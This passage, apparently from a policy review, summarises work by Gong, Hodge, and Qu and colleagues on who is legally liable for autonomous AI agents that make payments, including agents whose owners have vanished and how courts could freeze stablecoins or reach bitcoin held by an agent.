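*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) likewise treats a person or institution as legally responsible for what an agent does. Software cannot become a customer in regulated finance on its own, because a firm has to open an account, check identities and decide who is liable if something goes wrong. In decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain handle lending and trading, an address controlled by software can already take part. Gong therefore expects experiments to begin there, but does not regard it as safer.

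This division of duties works best when a company hosts both the agent and its wallet, but many agents may have no such host. Hodge notes that x402 was not designed to record who is responsible for a payment, and that most participants do not use the voluntary registers where owners can claim their agents.

If the person who deployed an agent has disappeared, a court still needs someone or something to act against. Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal status, like a company's, so that victims could sue them and courts could fine them. They worry that owners would use this status to escape blame, so they would prefer that courts act directly against the agent's funds and still hold liable anyone who enabled the agent or profited from it. Courts could reach USDC or USDT fairly easily, because the issuer can freeze the coins. To reach bitcoin, they would need the key, the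 computer that holds it or the cooperation of a seller the agent pays.
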